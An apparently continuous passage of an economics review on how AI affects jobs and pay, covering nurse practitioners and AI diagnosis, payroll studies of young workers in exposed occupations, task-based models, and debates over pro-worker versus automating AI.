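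General internists, who treat adults without surgery, look safer from AI than radiologists at first. They earn most of their money by talking to and examining patients, which AI can't fully take over. In 2020, their two largest sources of Medicare income were office visits by existing patients, at $1.76 billion, and continuing care of patients in hospital, at $1.3 billion. Radiologists' largest source was CT scans, at $1.13 billion.

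But Dranove and Garthwaite note that if AI makes the diagnosis and recommends the treatment, a nurse practitioner could collect the information it needs instead of a doctor. An internist could therefore lose work to a nurse working with AI, even though neither alone could replace the internist. This is less likely if the information depends on subtle impressions, such as how a patient reacts to a question, although a doctor isn't necessarily better than a nurse at noticing them.

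### Can AI be seen in pay or employment?

According to Autor, the number of nurse practitioners in the United States rose from 81,000 in 2011 to about 224,000 in 2022, roughly 10% a year. Their median pay in 2022 was $125,900, and official projections showed employment growing by about another 40% over the following decade. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so generative AI can't explain the growth up to that year. Because employment was already rising and was projected to keep rising, continued growth since then would not be evidence that AI had caused it.

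Doctors' pay is just as hard to interpret. Dranove and Garthwaite cite average incomes in 2017 of nearly $350,000 for all physicians, about $250,000 in primary care and nearly $500,000 for surgeons. Because doctors are in short supply and their fees follow a fixed scale, these incomes could stay high for years after AI had made diagnosis easier.

If nurses were taking over diagnosis with AI, we would expect primary care doctors' pay to fall relative to surgeons', because surgeons' work depends less on diagnosis. We would also expect employment of nurse practitioners to grow faster after clinics adopted AI, especially in states that let them practise independently. Similar growth in all states would more likely reflect an ageing population or the shortage of doctors.

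### What if patients ask the AI themselves?

The argument that nurses will benefit depends on patients using the AI through a nurse. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. Microsoft has not given a start date.

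MAI-DxO chooses its own questions, so patients who can describe their symptoms may not need a nurse to collect the information. In the two-task model this would not hurt nurses, because every patient needs an hour of human care no matter who obtains the diagnosis. But many real visits consist of little more than a diagnosis and a prescription or some reassurance.

Suppose 100 people with a sore throat would each have spent 15 minutes with a nurse, or 1,500 minutes in total. An AI tells 70 of them to rest at home, which removes 1,050 minutes of nurses' work. It also persuades 20 other people, who would have ignored more worrying symptoms, to see a nurse for 45 minutes each. That adds 900 minutes, so nurses' total work falls by only 10%. If the AI persuaded just five people to come in, it would fall by 55%.

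Patients are also less likely than nurses to notice when the AI is wrong. Autor's warning about the fuse box applies even more to them than to an inexperienced clinician, since most have no medical training. A nurse could help by checking the AI's advice, but the Kenyan clinicians were poor at deciding when to follow such advice, which suggests that nurses would need training for that too.

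## Which workers have gained or lost since generative AI spread?

Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that only about 4% of American workers whose jobs include evaluating the condition or treatment of patients and clients use generative AI for that task.

Researchers surveyed almost 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for their occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which ones AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but fewer than 3% of tasks were done with its help by more than half of the people who did them.

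Bick and colleagues also checked how well exposure scores had predicted use.

| Occupation | Share expected to use AI, given its exposure | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |

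Some of these shares may be unreliable, because the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. The researchers suggest that privacy rules and fixed procedures limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people who decide how they work find uses that the scores don't include.

The best exposure score accounted for 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations, but only about 9% of the differences between individual workers. Most studies of AI and employment still compare occupations by exposure, because payroll and census records don't show who uses AI. One advantage of this approach is that it includes workers who don't use AI but can still lose work to it, such as receptionists.

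### The youngest workers in the most exposed jobs

The best-known of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The researchers followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

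Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers had no such gap. The next table compares the most and least exposed groups, using firms the researchers could follow back to 2018.

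| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed jobs minus growth in the least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18 percentage points |
| 26–30 | −5 |
| 31–34 | −1 |
| 35–40 | 0 |
| 41–49 | +3 |
| 50 and over | −1 |

Only the figure for the youngest workers is statistically significant. They make up less than a tenth of the workforce in the data, so their losses hardly affect the total. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed jobs and 6% overall.

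Firms reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer rather than dismissing more. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in other occupations.

### Does it matter how people use the AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested whether employment fell most where AI automates work. They used the Anthropic Economic Index, which labels conversations with Claude by whether the user delegates a task or works through it with the AI. For each occupation, they estimated how much of the related use was automation and how much augmentation.

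Where the automation share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. A higher augmentation share had no clear link to employment growth among the youngest workers, but was linked to about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49. Newer releases of the Index gave similar results.

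We would expect this if AI were replacing young workers, and a general slump in office hiring would have a harder time explaining it. But the labels describe how people use Claude, which doesn't determine whether their work gains or loses value. The Index may also link conversations to the wrong occupations. Bick and colleagues point out that programs usually classify chats without information about the user's job. A lawyer who polishes a contract may therefore count as an editor. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task.

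These errors are not random, because they assign too many conversations to a few generic tasks. They could therefore create an apparent relationship, whereas random errors would only weaken one. Surveying workers about which tasks they delegate would be a stronger test.

### Textbook knowledge and experience

One interpretation of the age gap is that AI replaces tasks that firms used to give to junior workers and supports the work of senior ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. For example, a new law graduate may know how to find the relevant cases, while a partner knows which argument will persuade a particular judge. Because AI is trained on text, it should be better at replacing the graduate's knowledge than the partner's.

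The payroll data are broadly consistent with this. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for experienced workers holds after adjusting for education, but the result for young workers does not. This is unsurprising because the researchers measured codified knowledge partly by how much schooling a job requires.

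In the customer support study, novices gained the most from AI, yet young people are losing jobs in the same occupation. Both can happen because when AI makes novices faster, a company needs fewer hours of work, and it can cut those hours by not replacing people who leave. People who would have been hired as novices then have to look for work elsewhere, even though the novices already employed have become more productive.

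### Interest rates, over-hiring and fewer vacancies

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed those increases for the gap. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate increase but before ChatGPT's release. AI could do little of the work in those occupations in 2022, so it is unlikely to have caused the early part of the decline.

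Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the 18-point gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI hardly changed. Their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect on office work in 2022. The timing is better evidence that interest rates don't explain the whole gap, because it kept widening for years after rates peaked.

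Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation for the decline. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, but over-hiring does not explain the remaining 17. Technology companies were known for over-hiring, but excluding them made the gap only slightly smaller.

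A shortage of vacancies could also produce an age gap, even if AI had no effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, while many workers in less exposed jobs started at 18. If every employer cut hiring by the same proportion, 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs would be affected most, because more of them are still trying to enter those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

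Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. If graduates are struggling because AI can do what they learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. But if the cause is something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

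The 19% figure also describes ADP's customers better than the United States as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll data, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was more than 20 points in both. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights responses may explain part of this.

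Unemployment figures also show no sign of a wider crisis. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed.

AI probably caused some of the gap since 2024, particularly in office industries, but it is unlikely to have caused the initial drop. No one has established how much of the gap it caused.

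### Are the firms that use AI the ones hiring fewer juniors?

If AI is replacing junior workers, we might expect firms that use it to hire fewer of them than other firms do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and customer support specialists.

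They found the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots than at those that didn't. Encouragement also had no detectable effect on total employment, hiring or departures, even when employers provided their own chatbot and training. Workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

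This is strong evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys AI and stops recruiting. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because the firms that did not encourage AI were also exposed to it. Even at workplaces with no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work, although only 7% did so daily. AI could also reduce employment at firms that had not adopted it, if they cut hiring because they expected AI to improve or lost business to competitors that used it. Finally, the data end in December 2024, when few firms had AI agents that could complete long tasks by themselves.

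SIEPR cites a study in which employment at American firms rose by 10% in the two years after they adopted business versions of AI, mainly at the firms that spent the most on AI per worker. Growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, so this result doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

French firms expect a different result. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Firms expected higher productivity, moderately lower employment and no significant fall in their selling prices over the next three years. These expectations are consistent, because if prices don't fall, customers have no new reason to buy more, and more productive firms need fewer workers to meet the same demand.

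### One task or a little of everything

Firms' use of AI can also affect jobs with the same average exposure very differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a worker is better off if AI takes over a few tasks completely than if it does a little of everything.

Suppose two people each work ten hours a day, divided equally between five tasks, and every hour is worth $30 to their employers. AI makes the first worker's time 20% less valuable in all five tasks. It makes the second worker's time worthless in one task but doesn't affect its value in the other four. Average exposure is 20% in both cases.

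| | Value of a day's work |
|---|---|
| Either worker, before AI | $300 |
| AI affects all five tasks | $240 |
| AI replaces one task, and the worker's hours stay the same | $240 |
| AI replaces one task, and the worker moves those two hours to the others | $300 |

The first worker has no unaffected task to move to, while the second can spend the extra two hours on the other work and loses nothing if the employer has enough of it. In practice those hours might be worth less than $30 each, so the second worker would lose something, but usually less than the first.

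To test this, Hampole and colleagues used online CVs to find out which American firms employed people to build AI systems between 2010 and 2023, and what the systems did. They compared descriptions of each firm's systems with the O\*NET tasks of its occupations. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so they predicted each firm's adoption from the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually recruited from.

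An occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14% when its average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. The share rose by about 8% when exposure was one standard deviation more uneven across the occupation's tasks, with the average unchanged. Employers also asked less often in job advertisements for skills related to the tasks that AI affected.

Firms that used AI also grew faster, which offset the remaining losses. Within a firm, highly paid and highly exposed occupations shrank by about 3.5% relative to the lowest-paid ones. But the firms that employed the most exposed workers grew enough that those jobs' share of total employment rose slightly. Food preparation's share fell despite its low exposure, because restaurants and similar employers used little AI and grew more slowly.

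This is some of the best evidence for both the displacement and productivity effects of AI, but most of it comes from systems built for one purpose, such as forecasting demand or detecting fraud. A language model can help with reading, writing and analysis in the same job, so its effects may be spread more evenly across tasks. If they are, workers will be less able to shift their time to other tasks, and the 8% gain will be a poor guide to the effects of the current technology.

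### When the customer uses the AI

Freelancers can lose work without any firm automating a job, because clients can use AI instead of hiring them. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients pay freelancers to do. Content writing made up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations and 1.3% of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Video and animation, which people rarely do with ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

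Of 63 categories of work, 43 either had relatively high ChatGPT use and lost share or had relatively low use and gained share. Web development lost more share than any other category between early 2025 and early 2026, although it accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT conversations. People who build websites with AI often use dedicated programming tools, so a sample of chats probably misses much of that use.

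Among freelance projects involving AI, clients increasingly wanted videos, social media campaigns or connections between AI and other software between 2023 and 2025, while AI-generated written content lost share. This looks like a weak bundle being split, with clients writing the text themselves and paying someone to deliver the finished campaign. But because the data cover postings rather than people, we can't tell from them whether the writers now make videos or have left the market.

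### What has happened to pay?

The task models make sharper predictions about pay than about employment, but so far pay has barely changed in more exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. In the ADP data, base salaries changed similarly in both groups, for young and older workers. *AI and the US labour market*, an ECB analysis, also found no divergence in wages between occupations at high and low risk of AI substitution between 2019 and 2025, although employment growth did diverge.

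Autor and Thompson's model predicts fewer young workers and higher pay if AI is removing the easy tasks from exposed jobs, but fewer young workers and lower pay if it is only reducing the amount of work. If the number of workers falls and pay stays the same, the two effects on pay could be cancelling out, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, or employers could be reluctant to cut wages. Base salaries also exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know which tasks workers in each job have stopped doing since 2022, not only how exposed the job was.

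### Have less expert workers moved in?

Agrawal and colleagues' central prediction is that people who lack a scarce skill will enter better work once a machine supplies it. Young graduates' losses don't refute this, because if AI copies textbook knowledge, graduates, like the doctors in the diagnosis example, have spent years acquiring what the machine now provides. In that case, the people expected to gain are those without the qualification.

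Humlum and Vestergaard found some signs of this in Denmark, where chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared. They moved mostly into IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials. Those who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But there were too few of them to raise average earnings much. If 4% of chatbot users gained 12 points each, the average for all users would rise by only half a point.

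AI may have helped these people do jobs they couldn't do before. But people eager to change careers may also be quick to try new software, and moving to a better-paid occupation raises earnings with or without AI.

OpenAI has found that 43.5% of work messages to ChatGPT that match an occupation's specific tasks concern an occupation other than the user's own. Some of these messages probably come from people doing their own jobs, such as lawyers editing contracts, whose work is classified under another occupation. The figure may therefore overstate how often workers take on other occupations' tasks, such as salespeople programming. The same classification problem affects the Anthropic Economic Index.

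The other half of the prediction, that experts' skill premium shrinks as newcomers arrive, remains largely untested. The Danish study compares chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations. If new competitors had lowered everyone's pay in an occupation by 5%, the comparison would have shown no effect, because users and non-users would have lost equally.

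## Should developers aim to augment workers instead of replacing them?

Some economists think developers should start building different kinds of AI now, without waiting to learn how AI affects experts' pay. Brynjolfsson, like Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, wants more tools that extend what workers can do and fewer that replace them. AI companies often describe their goal in similar terms. In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people". Tadepalli, who quotes him, thinks companies like this language because it sounds better than admitting that they plan to automate almost all work. He also doubts that a developer's aim determines who gains, as do Agrawal and colleagues.

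### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation begins with who owns knowledge. An employer can't take an experienced engineer's know-how away from her, so it has to pay her well and listen to her. Once a machine has copied the know-how, the employer can own the copy. Workers then lose bargaining power, and political power becomes more concentrated along with wealth.

A government could tax the machines' owners and share out the money, but the recipients would depend on the people who control the technology and would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a person's. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists expected the winners from trade to compensate the losers, but he argues that the winners gained power and went back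 on the deal.

He also thinks that machines that copy people create less value than machines that do something new. Suppose machines had taken over all the work of ancient Greece, from weaving tunics to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine.

Brynjolfsson gives a reason why each of three groups favours automation anyway:

- Researchers like to copy human skills because they already know that the task is possible.
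- Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a worker in one task than to redesign the business, and labour is the largest cost at almost every company.
- Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

Taxes can distort a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. Suppose a worker would do an hour's work for $30 after tax, but taxes raise the employer's cost to $40. A machine that does the same work uses $35 of resources and costs the firm $37 with tax. The firm chooses the machine, even though the machine uses $5 more of resources than the worker would.

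Brynjolfsson wants researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that do more than people could alone. He is more cautious about what governments should do, because officials probably can't identify in advance which technologies augment people. He therefore prefers broad incentives, such as lighter taxes on wages and support for training.

### Tools for mechanics and delivery riders

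Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to promote "pro-worker" AI, which makes people's expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics.

The Automator gives an untrained person instructions for each step, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The Assistant helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also lets junior mechanics compete with senior ones. Liftoff teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with so few specialists that newcomers hardly threaten anyone. Only Liftoff is clearly pro-worker, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such tools may be rare.

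One of their real examples has measured results. Food delivery riders in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which is difficult for riders with impaired hearing. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that speaks a rider's typed messages and turns the customer's reply into text. Riders with impaired hearing had been getting more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and these riders began to outperform other riders.

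Acemoglu and colleagues call the chatbot pro-worker, but it fits their expertise-levelling class better, because it lets one group of riders do what other riders could already do. It also copies an ordinary human ability, so it counts as automation by the engineering test. Agrawal and colleagues could use this case to show that replacing a skill with a machine helps people who lack that skill.

### Why might firms automate too much?

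Acemoglu and colleagues concede that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI development is aimed at automation, and they rely on anecdotal evidence that much of it is. But they explain why a firm might automate even if this makes the economy less productive.

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour but could earn only $25 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $35. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, while the worker loses $15, so together they are $10 worse off. Both would do better than with the machine if they agreed on a wage of $30, but such deals are often hard to reach. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

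Developers have reasons to favour automation. The largest AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups tend to make products that those companies might buy. Many researchers also see machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu called this a "replacing humans agenda" in Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026). Speakers on a panel reported by MIT Sloan warned that design choices become much harder to change once a system is in wide use.

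Gans objects that economists should first identify something the market fails to price, such as pollution, and that the proposed policies have no obvious link to any such failure. The wage example is a partial answer, since the firm ignores the worker's loss. But it is a reason to reduce automation of well-paid work in general, not to subsidize particular tools. It also leaves out other workers. If the worker is a doctor and the machine diagnoses illness, nurses' gains could outweigh the $10 loss.

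### Do tools built to automate make bad assistants?

Developers might have a practical reason to prefer augmentation if it produced better work. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) argues that a tool that tries to automate a task and fails also makes a bad assistant. Its example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving startled, out-of-practice pilots to fly. A head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight, avoids this problem because the pilot is flying the whole time.

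Autor and Manyika apply the same argument to radiology. They write that radiologists became less accurate when using an AI tool called CheXpert, but the experiment they cite found no change in accuracy on average.

That experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, involved 227 radiologists and the records of 324 patients with chest X-rays. The researchers randomly varied whether a radiologist saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They measured accuracy by comparing each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

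On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, so combining the two could help. But when the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's and, on average, no closer to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history did move their estimates 4% closer to the specialists'.

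Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it predicted with confidence that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also did harm when a radiologist working without it would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

One reason is that the radiologists counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the probability to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 75%. This adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

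The experiment shows, as Autor and Manyika claim, that an accurate tool can be a poor assistant. But it didn't test whether a tool designed for collaboration would do better, because every radiologist with AI help received the same kind of predictions. A direct test would give some radiologists a tool that pointed to the shadow, explained its reasoning and took the patient's history into account. CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only the X-ray, so today's AI might give different results even if it weren't designed for collaboration.

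*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also provides evidence for dividing cases between people and AI. In its online fact-checking experiment, it was best to let AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Once the work was divided this way, also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. People made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. For tasks like these, a developer who wants accurate decisions may do better to automate some cases completely than to assist with all of them. Neither experiment measured pay.

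### Computers, the internet and inequality

Agrawal and colleagues argue that computers and the internet extended people's abilities but also widened inequality, and they base this on several studies.

For computers, they cite Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) on the polarisation of American wages, and Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2014), who studied eleven countries over 25 years. High-wage and low-wage work expanded relative to middle-wage work. Barth and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence. They matched businesses' software spending with their employees' pay and found that this spending raised the earnings of high-wage workers more than those of low-wage workers, both within and between firms.

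Agrawal and colleagues cite Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), who found that broadband benefited people with the highest incomes, and Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012), who found that the internet benefited the places with the highest incomes. People with less education gained less.

These studies weaken the claim that augmentation reduces inequality between workers. They are less relevant to the Turing Trap, which is mainly about power moving from workers to the owners of machines. A computer that makes lawyers more valuable and clerks less so can widen the pay gap while leaving lawyers with strong bargaining power. But the share of US income going to workers as a group also fell while computers spread, from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016, according to Acemoglu and colleagues.

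Agrawal and colleagues suggest that developers look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. This advice is easier to follow than "augment people", because anyone can look up which skills pay well today. But it depends on a forecast of who will gain. In the diagnosis example, nurses gain only if the AI is cheap, the law lets them use it, and it leaves little of the diagnosis to doctors.

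### Can anyone certify a tool as pro-worker?

Tadepalli argues that no one can certify a tool as good for workers without knowing how it will change the rest of the economy, including how much more of a product people will buy. His test case is More Like This, an AI search tool at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners check whether inventions are new. When an examiner finds a relevant document, the tool suggests similar ones, even if they use different terms. By June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features.

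Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because it could let examiners make deeper comparisons than before. They add that it may simply save labour if it only speeds up existing work. In an invented example, 100 examiners spend 20 hours on each application, eight of them searching, and the tool cuts the search to two hours.

| What the office does with the saved time | Examiners | Applications a year | Hours per application |
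|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 8,000 | 20 |
| Cuts staff | 70 | 8,000 | 14 |
| Clears a backlog | 100 | 11,400 | 14 |
| Makes deeper comparisons | 100 | 8,000 | 20 |

The tool is the same in the last three rows, which supports Tadepalli's argument. But the patent office is a government agency, so the government can decide whether the office will cut staff rather than having to forecast it. It has much less control over what a private employer does with the same software.

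Acemoglu and colleagues face this problem with two apps for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results with a camera. Amazon manages delivery drivers with Amazon Flex, which monitors them and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker. They guess that the two apps use much the same technology, and say that the difference lies in "intention". But they can't predict whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion for tighter control too, and the developer's good intentions would do little to protect workers if they did.

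Still, Tadepalli overstates his case when he says AI's effect on labour is a property of the economy and not of AI. A mechanic on $79,000 a year earns about $38 an hour. If the Automator lets anyone do the job, and plenty of people earn only $20 an hour elsewhere, mechanics' pay will fall towards $20, no matter how many more planes need maintenance. The Assistant would not have this effect in the same economy, because it still requires a trained user. We can therefore sometimes predict how a tool will affect one occupation's pay from the expertise needed to use the tool.

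The Automator also opens a better-paid job to people who could not do it before, so whether the tool is good for workers overall is a different question. Both sides agree that expertise-levelling helps some workers and hurts others, but they judge it by different standards, and better forecasts would not settle which one to use. Acemoglu and colleagues do not call a technology "unambiguously pro-worker" if some workers lose. Agrawal and colleagues count a technology as a success if workers' total pay rises and the skill premium shrinks.

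### Which policies need a forecast?

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, argues that technology's effects on jobs are too messy and unpredictable for a government plan to direct. That is a good objection to governments choosing particular tools, but many policies don't require them to. The table lists the nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose.

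| Policy | Must the government predict a tool's effect on workers? |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to steer AI | Yes, unless it also controls staffing and pay |
| Build AI expertise in government | No |
| Fund research on AI that works well with people | Yes, if the goal is higher pay |
| Offer prizes to competing developers | Yes, if the goal is higher pay |
| Tax hiring and machines equally | No |
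| Enforce competition law against dominant AI firms | No |
| Give workers a say in how employers use AI | No |
| Protect people's expertise from unpaid use in training AI | No |
| Loosen occupational licensing | No, but it needs evidence on safety |

Research grants and prizes can still improve the quality of work. A trial could compare examiners with and without a new search tool, and the government could reward the developer whose tool leads to the best decisions. But the trial could not show how pay would change once every office used the tool, because pay also depends on how many people can then do the job and how much of the work customers want.

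Paying people whose work trains AI comes closest to what Gans asks for, because it puts a price on a contribution that companies often take for free. In the customer support study, for example, the AI learned from the best agents' conversations, but those agents benefited least from it. However, working out how much each person contributed is difficult.

Tadepalli accepts that policies on tax, competition, workers' voice, intellectual property and licensing are coherent, but he sees them as ways to redistribute income rather than to create a better kind of AI. This is a fair description of some of them, but equal taxes would also stop firms from buying machines that use more resources than the workers they replace.

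Equal taxes can also hurt some workers. In the diagnosis example, nurses gain if the AI costs 0.4 per diagnosis. A tax that raised the price to 0.6 would remove their gain and protect the best-paid doctors. Cutting taxes on wages would reduce the bias against hiring without making the AI more expensive, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

Regulators can also reform licensing without forecasting wages, by testing whether nurses diagnose safely with AI and changing the rules if they do. But the reform would help expertise-levelling tools spread, so Acemoglu and colleagues are recommending a policy whose effect on workers is, by their own account, ambiguous.

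Redistribution needs the least foresight, because a government can wait to see whose income falls. Brynjolfsson suggests expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low-earning Americans. It would reach both a translator who had lost work to AI and a driver whose fares had fallen, and no one would have to classify the software responsible as automation or augmentation.

The main objection to relying on redistribution is the argument in "The Turing Trap" that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to end the payments. But owners with that much influence could probably also block taxes or rules meant to steer what they build. The argument is therefore a better reason to act while workers still have bargaining power than to choose augmentation over redistribution.

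## What happens when machines can do the remaining tasks too?

Workers can bargain only while employers need them for something machines can't do as cheaply. In the diagnosis example, employers need them for the hour of care each patient requires (task 2). When an AI diagnosis costs 0.4, a nurse can earn up to 0.84 for two hours of care, compared with 0.60 in other work.

Suppose a machine can also provide the care, at a price of *d* per patient. The price of a treated case stays at 1, and the number of patients is fixed. A nurse working with the AI cares for 0.7 patients an hour, so an employer will pay at most 0.7*d* an hour. Nurses can earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere, so they leave once *d* falls below about 0.43. A doctor who treats whole cases alone saves the employer the price of both machines, 0.4 + *d*.

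| Machine's price for care (*d*) | Nurse's highest pay | Doctor's highest pay | Left over when machines treat a case alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 (in other work) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 (in other work) | 0.60 (in other work) | 0.50 |

AI first makes nurses' work more valuable, and then a machine takes it over. Doctors keep working longer than nurses in this example because they lose no time to splitting the job. But if an AI diagnosis cost less than about 0.17, doctors would earn more by letting the AI diagnose and only giving care, so they would stop working at the same point as nurses. The amount in the last column goes to the employer or the machine's owner, unless competition lowers the price of treatment and patients gain instead.

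### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Even before machines can do a whole job, it matters whether AI can work without a person. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) model firms in which workers attempt problems and ask an expert when they get stuck. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. Autonomous AI can attempt problems itself or give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise. They assume that there are always more problems to work on, and enough computing power that some AI is left over after helping people.

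Suppose each problem takes a day, and each request for help takes half a day of an expert's time. An autonomous AI agent that can solve 50% of problems needs help with the other half, so one expert can supervise four agents. If the expert can solve 90% of problems, the team solves 3.6 a day. Each agent costs the equivalent of 0.5 solved problems a day, because it could solve that many alone. The four agents together cost 2, which leaves 1.6 for the expert, who would earn 0.9 working alone.

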